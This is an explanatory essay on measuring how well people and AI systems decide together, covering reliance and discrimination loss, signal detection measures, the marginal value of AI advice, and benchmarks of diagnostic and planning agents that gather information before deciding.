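Suppose someone ignores the image quality and follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements. They can expect to get 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 22 of the 40 disagreements right, for a total of 77. Their reliance level is ideal, so they have no reliance loss, and the whole shortfall of 7 is discrimination loss. In units of Δ it is 7/4, or 1.75. A loss above 1 means they would have done better by always following the AI.

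Other habits produce different losses, shown here as numbers of cases before dividing by Δ:

| How the person treats disagreements | Reliance level | Total right | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on sharp images only | 70% | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in a random 70% | 70% | 77 | 0 | 7 |
| Follows the AI in a random half | 50% | 75 | 4 | 5 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80 | 4 | 0 |
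| Never follows the AI | 0% | 70 | 14 | 0 |

This approach resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues noticed in earlier research. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to be using it too little, but researchers who apply the usual definition often find that most of the errors come from over-reliance. Both can happen with the person who follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements. On average, they accept wrong advice in 10.5 cases and reject correct advice in 7.5, so over-reliance accounts for more of their errors. But following the AI in only half of the disagreements would lower their score from 77 to 75.

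Measuring losses in payoffs also shows which mistakes matter. Someone who follows the AI on all 28 sharp images and two blurred ones has a reliance level of 75%, which is too high, but their expected loss is only two-thirds of a case. Dividing by Δ can produce a huge result when a person and an AI have little to gain from each other, so it helps to report the undivided losses as well.

### Three experiments reanalyzed

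Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked people online whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They reported that people did better, and accepted more of the AI's recommendations, when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that participants in every condition would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Even an ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than that, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. People had little to contribute because they were right 51% of the time without the AI, which was right 87% of the time.

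The reanalysis also compared people who saw the AI's overall accuracy with people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. The reason isn't obvious, since a single accuracy figure can't show which reviews the AI gets wrong.

Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone, but explanations of its answers brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than an ideal decider would, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations. Users therefore needed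 help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, since making them more skeptical of it in general would have done little good.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the prediction at once, so the same raw score was a worse result for that group. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall use of the AI closer to the ideal without helping them judge when to use it.

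Later work gives another reason to look at discrimination separately. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) returned to the hotel reviews in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They found that heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Random highlighting gives no information about whether a review is fake, so people may simply have become more willing to follow an accurate AI.

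*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, as usually defined, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

People can better tell when the AI is right if its stated confidence is informative. In an experiment with 110 people, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) held the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. People's final accuracy was 67% when confidence was uninformative and 78% when it separated the answers almost perfectly. That is a large gain, but they could have done better. Someone who accepted every confident answer and was right 55% of the time on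 the rest, the average for people before they saw advice, would have reached about 85%.

### How much evidence people require

Two people can be equally accurate and still make very different mistakes. Suppose two analysts each examine 200 files, of which 100 match a suspect. The more cautious analyst misses 50 matches and wrongly flags 16 other files. The second misses 16 matches and wrongly flags 50 other files. Both are right about 134 of the 200 files.

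Signal detection theory is a way of separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. It uses the *hit rate* *H*, the share of true matches they flag, and the *false alarm rate* *F*, the share of other files they flag:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The *sensitivity*, *d*′, is 1 for both analysts, so they are equally good at telling matches from non-matches. The *criterion*, *c*, is 0.5 for the cautious analyst and −0.5 for the other. A person with a lower criterion says yes on weaker evidence.

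Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design of an AI tool changes this threshold. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was really present among them. The puzzles contained misleading words, so people could accept a false theme or miss a true one. The assistance came from GPT-4 outputs prepared in advance, with an accuracy of 70%. People did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten more without it, in one of five conditions:

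| Condition | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | – |
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (measured by the Brier score) or sensitivity. But all three groups that received recommendations accepted themes on significantly weaker evidence than people without AI. Those who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold for accepting themes between practice and test. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no such change, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

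The evidence that recommendations lowered the threshold is strong. The case for showing people evidence without a recommendation, rather than a plain recommendation, is weaker because the two groups differed by only about 1.7 standard errors. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, since people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but no different threshold. A direct test would compare how far recommendations moved the thresholds of experts and novices, but this study's participants were members of the public.

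A lower threshold isn't always worse. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's model was 1.16, which is very cautious. If true and false themes were equally common and both errors equally bad, the best criterion would be 0, and recommendations would have moved people toward it. In a criminal investigation, where a false accusation may be much worse than a missed match, the same shift could do serious harm that measuring accuracy alone would not reveal.

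Signal detection theory also applies when the signal is good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. A hit meant adopting correct advice that contradicted one's first answer, and a false alarm meant adopting wrong advice that did so. On average, people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and wrong opposing advice 20%. These averages give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either.

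Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's answer from the person who decides. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing AI advice. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 4.5 points overall, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a *d*′ of about 0.5, barely better than for people who received advice, but a criterion of −0.3. On these averages, the method helps mainly because tiebreakers side with the AI more often than people who receive advice do, and the AI was usually right.

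Sensitivity needs a benchmark too. The ideal decider in the hundred cases has a *d*′ of only about 1.1, because image quality is an imperfect clue. A low *d*′ can therefore mean either that people overlooked a clue or that they had none.

### What the AI adds to what a person already knows

An accurate AI is of little use to someone who already knows what it knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of an AI's information as

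*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*),

where *H* is what the person knows, *A* is the AI's signal, and *v* is the value of information when someone uses it ideally. In the hundred cases, the person's answers alone earn 70. Adding the AI's answers raises this to 80, so their marginal value is 10, and knowing the image quality as well brings another 4. Without that clue the person adds nothing to the AI, because the best policy is always to follow it.

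The marginal value can be larger than the AI's value on its own. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease and a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%, as in the earlier treatment example. A symptom is five times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, and so is an AI warning based on old records. Either one alone has no value here, because it raises the risk to only 9% and the doctor still shouldn't treat. If they are independent evidence, both together raise the risk to 34%, and the doctor should treat.

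Now suppose the AI gave its warning because it had found the same symptom in the patient's notes. The warning adds no new information, so the risk is still 9%. A doctor who mistakes it for independent evidence will think the risk is 34% and treat the patient, for a payoff of 80 instead of about 91. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Because of it, an informative AI can make a person's decisions worse.

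Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of AI advice equals its marginal value minus the loss from using it badly. In their model, people who neglect correlation, treating the AI's information as independent of their own, always gain from the advice when the two overlap little. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, giving them advice is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

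In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of marginal value with 421 people. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. They saw six facts about each house but could make little use of two, the year of remodeling and the quality of materials, because the researchers had labeled these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales.

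One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the first AI could have improved people's own estimates more. Ideal use of its predictions would have made the error 4.6 percentage points lower than the best use of those estimates alone, compared with 2.0 points lower for the other AI.

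The AI with more to add reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96. This is in the predicted direction, but the difference is small and the intervals overlap. The explanations mattered more. Some people saw a standard breakdown of how each fact had affected the prediction, and others saw the same breakdown with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. With highlights, the first AI reduced errors by 6.94 points and the second by 5.31. Without them, the first reduced errors by only about 5.9 points. If the groups were of equal size, the averages imply a reduction of about 6.3 points for the second AI without highlights, so the AI with more to add helped more only when people could see where its extra information lay.

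The same paper examined the judgements of 5,524 people who tried to spot fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to examine which clues people had missed. A flickering face was the clue the AI used best and unaided people used worst. People who saw the AI's prediction used this clue better, but still not as well as the AI did.

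### When nobody can compute the ideal

The hundred cases come with a simple clue and known success rates, which real tasks rarely have. A radiologist's next image will differ from every earlier one, so nobody can count how often the AI was right about that exact image. Critics can fairly object that a benchmark is no use for grading people if nobody can calculate it.

A careless calculation can reintroduce hindsight. If all 40 disagreements look different and an analyst uses each known outcome to pick the best choice, the "ideal" decider gets all 40 right and scores 95 instead of 84. The person who follows the AI at random then appears to lose 18 cases instead of 7, and 15 of those 18 losses look like poor discrimination.

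Guo and colleagues (2024) treat this inflated figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they use software to group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check the result on separate data. An ideal decider could use the same groups, so the true benchmark should be at least that high. Dividing X-rays into sharp and blurred is one such grouping, and a finer one might raise the benchmark above 84. The main results of the three reanalyses use the upper bound, which tends to exaggerate discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

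People may also know things that are missing from the data, such as how a patient looked. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest using people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for that knowledge. If adding those decisions to the data raises the benchmark, people knew something extra, and the higher figure is the right benchmark. If the payoffs are disputed, researchers can repeat the calculation for many scoring rules and see whether the ranking changes.

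These methods give a range for the benchmark. Someone who scores below the lower bound has missed a real opportunity, while a score between the bounds is hard to judge. The range is enough to compare two AI tools on a task with many recorded cases and reliable answers, but it does not help with a one-off decision.

People may fall short of the benchmark through lack of information rather than poor judgement. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people use an AI to avoid booking flights that will be delayed. Those who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the study's researchers blame the explanations for over-reliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, and the confidence figure on the screen did not take into account which answer the AI had given, so even an ideal decision-maker could not have worked out when to follow the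 AI. Similarly, someone who has never learned that the AI does worse on blurred X-rays can't be expected to take blur into account. Researchers can provide this information by stating the success rates or by giving people practice cases with answers before the test.

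## Diagnosis and planning: pricing the questions asked before deciding

In most experiments on AI advice, the researchers choose what each participant sees. Doctors and planners usually have to gather information themselves, and every question or test takes time or money. Two recent benchmarks measure how well AI systems gather information. The first puts a price on every test, and the second uses software to calculate how much it matters to know each missing fact.

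### A diagnosis and its bill

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, built from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnostician, a person or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request, so an order for "blood work" is too vague.

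The published cases don't include results for every test a sensible doctor might order. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to such requests, but this hinted that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fitted the rest of the case, without marking them as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems in only eight and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Still, the gatekeeper has the diagnosis when it invents a result, so invented results may be more clear-cut than real ones. In a sample case printed in the paper, the gatekeeper invented both the biopsy and the leg X-ray results that supported the AI's leading candidate, a rare disease.

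A visit costs $300 regardless of how many questions it includes, and tests cost their 2023 list prices at a large US health system. Another language model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
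| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own system, has one model (here OpenAI's o3) play a panel of five doctors. One tracks the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

### Why a lucky guess looks efficient

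Accuracy and cost do not show whether the diagnostician stopped investigating at the right time. Suppose the first few questions leave two possible diseases, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a $1,000 scan would tell them apart. Someone who skips the scan and names the more likely disease will be right 60% of the time. In those cases, the guesser looks more efficient than someone who ordered the scan, because both gave the same diagnosis and the guesser spent $1,000 less.

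Over many cases the luck averages out, and the guesser is right 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the other, but it still isn't clear who decided better. The $1,000 scan adds 0.4 correct diagnoses per patient, so it is worth its price only if a correct diagnosis is worth more than $2,500 ($1,000/0.4). Nori and colleagues do not put a value on a correct diagnosis. They can rank MAI-DxO above the physicians without one, because its budget version was both cheaper and more accurate, but choosing among MAI-DxO's settings would require it. The most expensive setting gets 5.6 percentage points more cases right than the budget one and costs $4,788 more per patient, which is about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis.

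The total bill also doesn't show which tests could have changed the diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. To judge whether the question about hand sanitizer was the best one to ask, an evaluator would need the probability of each explanation at that point, and nobody has calculated those probabilities for these cases.

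Repeating the diagnosis can expose a lucky guess. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and measured, after each answer, how often a separate diagnostic model named the right disease from the evidence so far. If that rate is 30%, stopping there is risky even when a single guess happens to be right. They used the rates to train a model when to stop, using pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer, with enough evidence to stop in one and too little in the other. This beat other training methods on both efficiency and success. However, the rate depends on which diagnostic model produces it, and it doesn't measure whether the next question is worth asking.

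### The physicians and the patients

The 21 physicians came from the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases are published online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that such conditions are artificial, since doctors can normally consult textbooks and colleagues. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that generalists might refer such complex cases to specialists. They also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as they could, and the physicians averaged 11.8 minutes on each. The 20% figure is a fair estimate of what generalists can do alone, from memory and in a hurry, but it is weak evidence of how well a hospital would diagnose the same patients.

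Other differences in the set-up probably did not put the physicians at a disadvantage. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, on which the AI systems did slightly better than on the full set. They also made one request at a time, while the AI systems could make several at once. When MAI-DxO was limited to one request at a time, its accuracy on those 56 cases stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

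The choice of cases is a more serious problem for using such a system in an ordinary clinic. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and none of these patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. A system that flags a possible rare disease in everyone would therefore face no penalty for false alarms. Many tests are also less useful when disease is rare, because even a positive result may leave the risk too low to justify treatment, as with the X-ray in the earlier cancer example. A system tuned on the journal's cases could easily order too many tests for patients in an ordinary clinic.

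*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital and does not invent test results. An agent that orders a test the hospital never did is told that no result exists, and is still charged for it. This brings back the hint that the Microsoft team removed, and it penalizes agents for taking a reasonable route that the hospital's doctors did not take. Neither solution is fully satisfactory, but this one at least gives agents only real test results.

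They also separate choosing tests from interpreting them. Each model diagnosed the same patients three times: from the opening information alone, after choosing its own tests, and with the whole record. The share of the evidence's value that the model captured is

(score with its own tests − score with the opening only) / (score with the whole record − score with the opening only).

A model that scores 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0 in the three conditions gains 1.0 of a possible 1.5 points, or two thirds. Most of the ten open-weight models gained between two fifths and four fifths of the possible points. In 45% of the cases that a model failed with its own tests, it also failed with the whole record, so better questions alone would not have been enough in those cases.

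A missed heart attack also lowers an average score about as much as a missed case of heartburn, so Wu and colleagues count dangerous misses separately. Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate model and the cheapest, with a median cost of $105, but it missed 30% of the conditions that needed urgent treatment, while a slightly less accurate model missed 24.5%.

Another approach is to check the diagnostician's steps against a list. *KlinikeBench* (2026) reports whether a model named the disease, ordered the required tests and asked the essential questions. One model trained on diagnosis got 44% of its diagnoses right but met the benchmark's strict standard in only 10% of cases. A list can catch a diagnostician who guesses without doing the necessary tests, but it can't show how much any item was worth to a particular patient.

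### Calculating the value of a missing fact

Planning problems make that calculation possible, because software can often find the best plan exactly. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a set of 43 tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The AI agent gets a request and some records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, either a person or a simulation, knows the missing facts but answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

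The score for a plan *x* is its loss. If today's true conditions make the plan impossible to carry out, the loss is 1. Otherwise it is

ℓ(*x*; θ) = min{1, [*f*(*x*; θ) − *z*(θ)] / |*z*(θ)|},

where θ is the problem, *f* is the plan's cost and *z* is the cost of the best plan. A 110 km route has a loss of 0.10 if the best route is 100 km. A route that gets a van back one minute late has a loss of 1, the same as a hopeless plan, so the score depends heavily on strict limits.

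The value of a hidden fact *h* is the regret from not knowing it:

Δ(*h*) = minₓ max{ℓ(*x*; θ), ℓ(*x*; θ′)},

where θ is the problem without the fact and θ′ is the problem with it. For each plan, the software takes the worse of the two losses, and then it picks the plan for which that worse loss is smallest. Suppose a van might have to be back by 10:00. The best route is 100 km without the deadline and 110 km with it. The short route has a loss of 1 if the deadline applies. The long route has a loss of 0 if it applies and 0.10 if not, so it is the safest plan and the regret is 0.10. If one plan were best either way, the regret would be 0 and there would be no reason to ask.

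By this measure, bad news has no value if it doesn't change the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not knowing the price. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it leads to a regret of 0.093.

In the paper's main example, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles:

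| Hidden fact | Regret knowing only the records | Regret knowing all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last over 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The first two facts show that the value of a question depends on what the agent already knows. Vehicle 1's deadline matters a lot at the start but hardly at all once the agent knows everything else, and the ride limit matters only in combination with other facts. The third fact is a control, which Tang and colleagues call a *twin*. It has the same form as the first and sounds just as important, but it doesn't change the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that thinks about its plan should learn the first more often than the twin.

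### What the models asked

Tang's team tested four models with a simulated operator. They also gave each model all the facts at the start, to see how well it could plan when nothing was missing:

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss, first plan | Loss, all facts given | Loss, final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
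| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the twins. This preference is weak, and each model ran only once on each task. The preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks for which the software could prove the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these but learned 37% of the facts that changed the plan and 39% of the twins. The evidence that missing information caused the loss is much stronger. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them, and 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out.

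Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, but only the first plan counts toward the main score. From a rejection, an agent learns that its plan is wrong and often which part failed, so a later plan can be good even if the agent chose its questions badly. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions and still cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The other three agents' losses differed widely on the first plan but were almost equal after revision.

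The operator's replies matter too. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator for one of the models. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies said that it was wrong or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary language model playing the same part left that fact out of only 7% of such replies, so the agent had less to work out for itself. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a simulated operator that leaves the fact out 48% of the time, and used it for the main tests. In this study the effect on the plans was small, with 7.6% of final plans impossible to carry out when people played the operator and 6.1% when the ordinary language model did. A real dispatcher might answer differently, because the participants were not experts in the tasks, read the facts from notes and could see a check of each plan.

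### Worst-case regret and expected value

Unlike regret, the expected value of information weights each possibility by its probability. In the van example, let *p* be the probability that the 10:00 deadline applies. Without an answer, the expected loss is *p* for the short route and 0.10 × (1 − *p*) for the long route. Asking removes the loss, so the answer is worth the smaller of these two amounts. It is worth 0.05 at *p* = 50% and 0.01 at *p* = 1%, while the regret is 0.10 in both cases.

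The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of a road closure that would add 5 km to the best route. The closure's regret is 0.05, half the deadline's, and the expected value of asking about it is 0.025. If the deadline has only a 1% chance of applying, an agent with one question left should ask about the road.

The two measures do identify the same facts as worthless. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, both measures are zero, whatever the probability. Because an average can't be larger than the worst case, regret is an upper limit on what the answer can be worth, in units of this loss.

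Regret can be calculated without probabilities, which helps when nobody knows how often dispatchers forget to mention a deadline. Expected value requires a probability for every possibility, and usually a penalty for asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate these probabilities, and the agent asks a question only when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, on tasks from guessing animals to choosing flights. But it depends on the model's estimates and looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it could fail to ask about the 25-minute ride limit, because knowing the limit doesn't help until the agent also knows the other facts.

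The regret labels also contain some hindsight, because they use the actual content of each hidden fact, which the agent can't know before it asks. Vehicle 2's new deadline of 10:40 turned out not to matter, but a deadline of 9:30 might have, so asking about vehicle 2 could have been reasonable. Even an ideal agent would therefore learn some of the twins. It should still learn the relevant facts more often, by favoring questions whose answers are most likely to change its plan. Nobody has yet calculated how large that gap should be, so although the difference between 52% and 41% shows that GPT-6.1 Sol was not very selective, we can't yet tell how far it fell short of the ideal.

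### Knowing when to stop

An agent also has to recognize when further questions are pointless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents factual questions and a search tool, then made the tool return irrelevant text. After each result, they asked the agent whether it was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the exchange did not carry over into the agent's own. The agents whose judgements they recorded called the irrelevant results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but then answered only one of those questions without further prompting. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

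An agent can reasonably keep searching if the tool might recover, and the original instructions did not mention the eight-action limit. But stating the limit did not make the smaller models respond to the evidence. They typically waited until their last action to answer, whether the limit was eight or sixteen, and the higher limit did not increase their success. Instructions to answer after five useless results in a row had only a partial effect. Software that enforced the same rule raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over tools that failed, recovered or worked throughout.

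For several models, a stated limit worked as well as the enforced rule, so success rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step with different histories. An agent that acts on its judgements should be more likely to give up on the tool after an unbroken run of useless results than when an earlier result was useful. Without help, none of the open models showed this pattern. An agent with a useful result may also have good reason to answer, but a separate analysis that allowed for this supported the same conclusion for the smaller models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop without help depended partly on the evidence. Most of the other models were small or old, so newer agents may do better.

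### When looking does harm

Free information normally can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. The exception is when getting the information changes the situation. For example, opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Donghua Zhang, 2026) uses 60 short puzzles about time travel to test whether agents notice this. In one, a dance troupe needs a dragon head, but there is a 70% chance that someone forgot to load it onto the van. The agent can go back and load it, but it can't change anything it has already learned from a record. If it first looks at a photo of the hall taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head still on its stand and can no longer load it. Looking therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Software scores each look by this fall in probability,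 so the look counts as a mistake even when the photo happens to show that someone loaded the head.

In the 30 puzzles with a record best left unread, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. The last three played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. They also seemed to understand the rule, because after reading the wrong record they nearly always either gave up the blocked change or tried it while predicting that it would fail. A sentence in the rules saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible prevented a third to a half of these mistakes. Putting the same sentence under every record cut the rates to 1–6%, although it did not say which record to avoid.

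## Planning tutors: recording each step before a choice

Most of what people consider before a choice goes unrecorded, unlike a doctor's order for a useless test. In the 1980s the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson built a program called Mouselab to record more of it. Mouselab is a form of process tracing that arranges the hidden boxes described earlier in a table of options, such as apartments with their rents and commuting times. Each box stays open only while the mouse pointer is on it, so the program records how long the person looked at each box and in what order.

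The order in which a person opens the boxes is a clue to their strategy. Someone who reads everything about one apartment before moving to the next may be adding up the merits of each. Someone who compares all the rents, then opens more boxes only for the cheap apartments, is probably eliminating options, a strategy that ignores some facts but takes much less effort.

In experiments with gambles, Payne, Bettman and Johnson found that people switched between such strategies as conditions changed. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, people concentrated on its payoffs. Under moderate time pressure they mainly worked faster. Under severe pressure they also looked at fewer facts and compared the options on one attribute at a time. Computer simulations suggested that switching was sensible, because a simple rule that a person has time to finish often picks a better option than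 a thorough rule that is cut short.

Mouselab shows how people search, but it is hard to judge from the record how well they searched, because opening a box takes only a little time and effort, and nobody knows exactly how much that is worth to each person.

### Putting a price on each click

A later version, Mouselab-MDP, solves this problem by charging a fee for each click. The person sees a map with a hidden gain or loss at each location and has to choose a route across it. Clicking on a location reveals its value. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* that people can click as much as they like before they set off, but not afterwards. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made in sequence. Here each choice is whether to pay to reveal another location,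 and which one, or to stop clicking and set off. The fee and the odds of every reward are known, so a computer can find the best strategy exactly on a small map and approximately on a large one.

Suppose three routes lead from the start, and each passes one stop on the way to a destination. Every stop is worth +1 or −1. The destinations of routes A and B are each worth +20 or −20, and route C's destination is worth +19 or −19. Each value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each click subtracts 1 from the score.

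Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average. If the person clicks on A's destination, there is a 50% chance that they find +20 and take route A. Otherwise, they can take another route, which is still worth 0 on average. The click raises the expected payoff from 0 to 10, a net gain of 9 after the fee. Clicking on B's destination is worth the same, and clicking on C's is worth 8.5. Clicking on a stop raises the expected payoff by only 0.5, which is less than the fee.

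So the person should open A's destination first. If it is +20, they should stop clicking, because B's destination can at best equal it and the stops matter too little to justify a click. If it is −20, a click on B's destination is again worth 9. If B's destination is also −20, they should take route C without looking, because even a destination worth −19 would be better than the other two, so a click there couldn't change the choice.

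This strategy finds +20 on the first click half the time and on the second a quarter of the time. It always makes the first click and makes the second half the time, so its expected score is

½ × 20 + ¼ × 20 + ¼ × 0 − 1.5 = 13.5.

### Grading the clicks or the strategy

Researchers use two measures to grade people on these maps. The simpler one is *click agreement*, the share of a person's clicks that the recommended strategy would also have made. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define it as

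agreement = consistent clicks / (consistent clicks + inconsistent clicks),

and count missing clicks as inconsistent if the person stops too early.

Their other measure, the *expected score*, is the expected payoff of the best route given what the person has revealed, minus the fees. Unopened locations count at their average value, so luck there doesn't affect the score.

A sensible person can do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Suppose someone on the small map opens C's destination first. If it is +19, they stop, since opening A would take 1 off their score for a 50% chance of adding 1. If it is −19, they open A, and if that is −20, they go to B without opening it. Their expected score is ½ × 19 + ¼ × 20 − 1.5 = 13.0, or 96% of the best possible. But their first click never agrees with the recommended strategy. Half the time they stop after that click, so their agreement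 is 0%. The other half, their second click is correct, so their agreement is 50%, which makes the average 25%.

Someone who opens B before A has an expected score of exactly 13.5, because the two routes are identical. If only the click that the algorithm happened to pick counts as correct, this person's agreement is also 25%. Counting every equally good click as correct would fix that, but the person who starts with C would still get no credit for a choice that was nearly as good.

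The expected score is the better measure of decision quality, though it still depends partly on what the person's clicks happen to reveal. In a single round, the best strategy on this map can score 19, 18 or −2. An evaluator therefore needs many rounds, or has to work out the person's strategy and simulate it on many maps.

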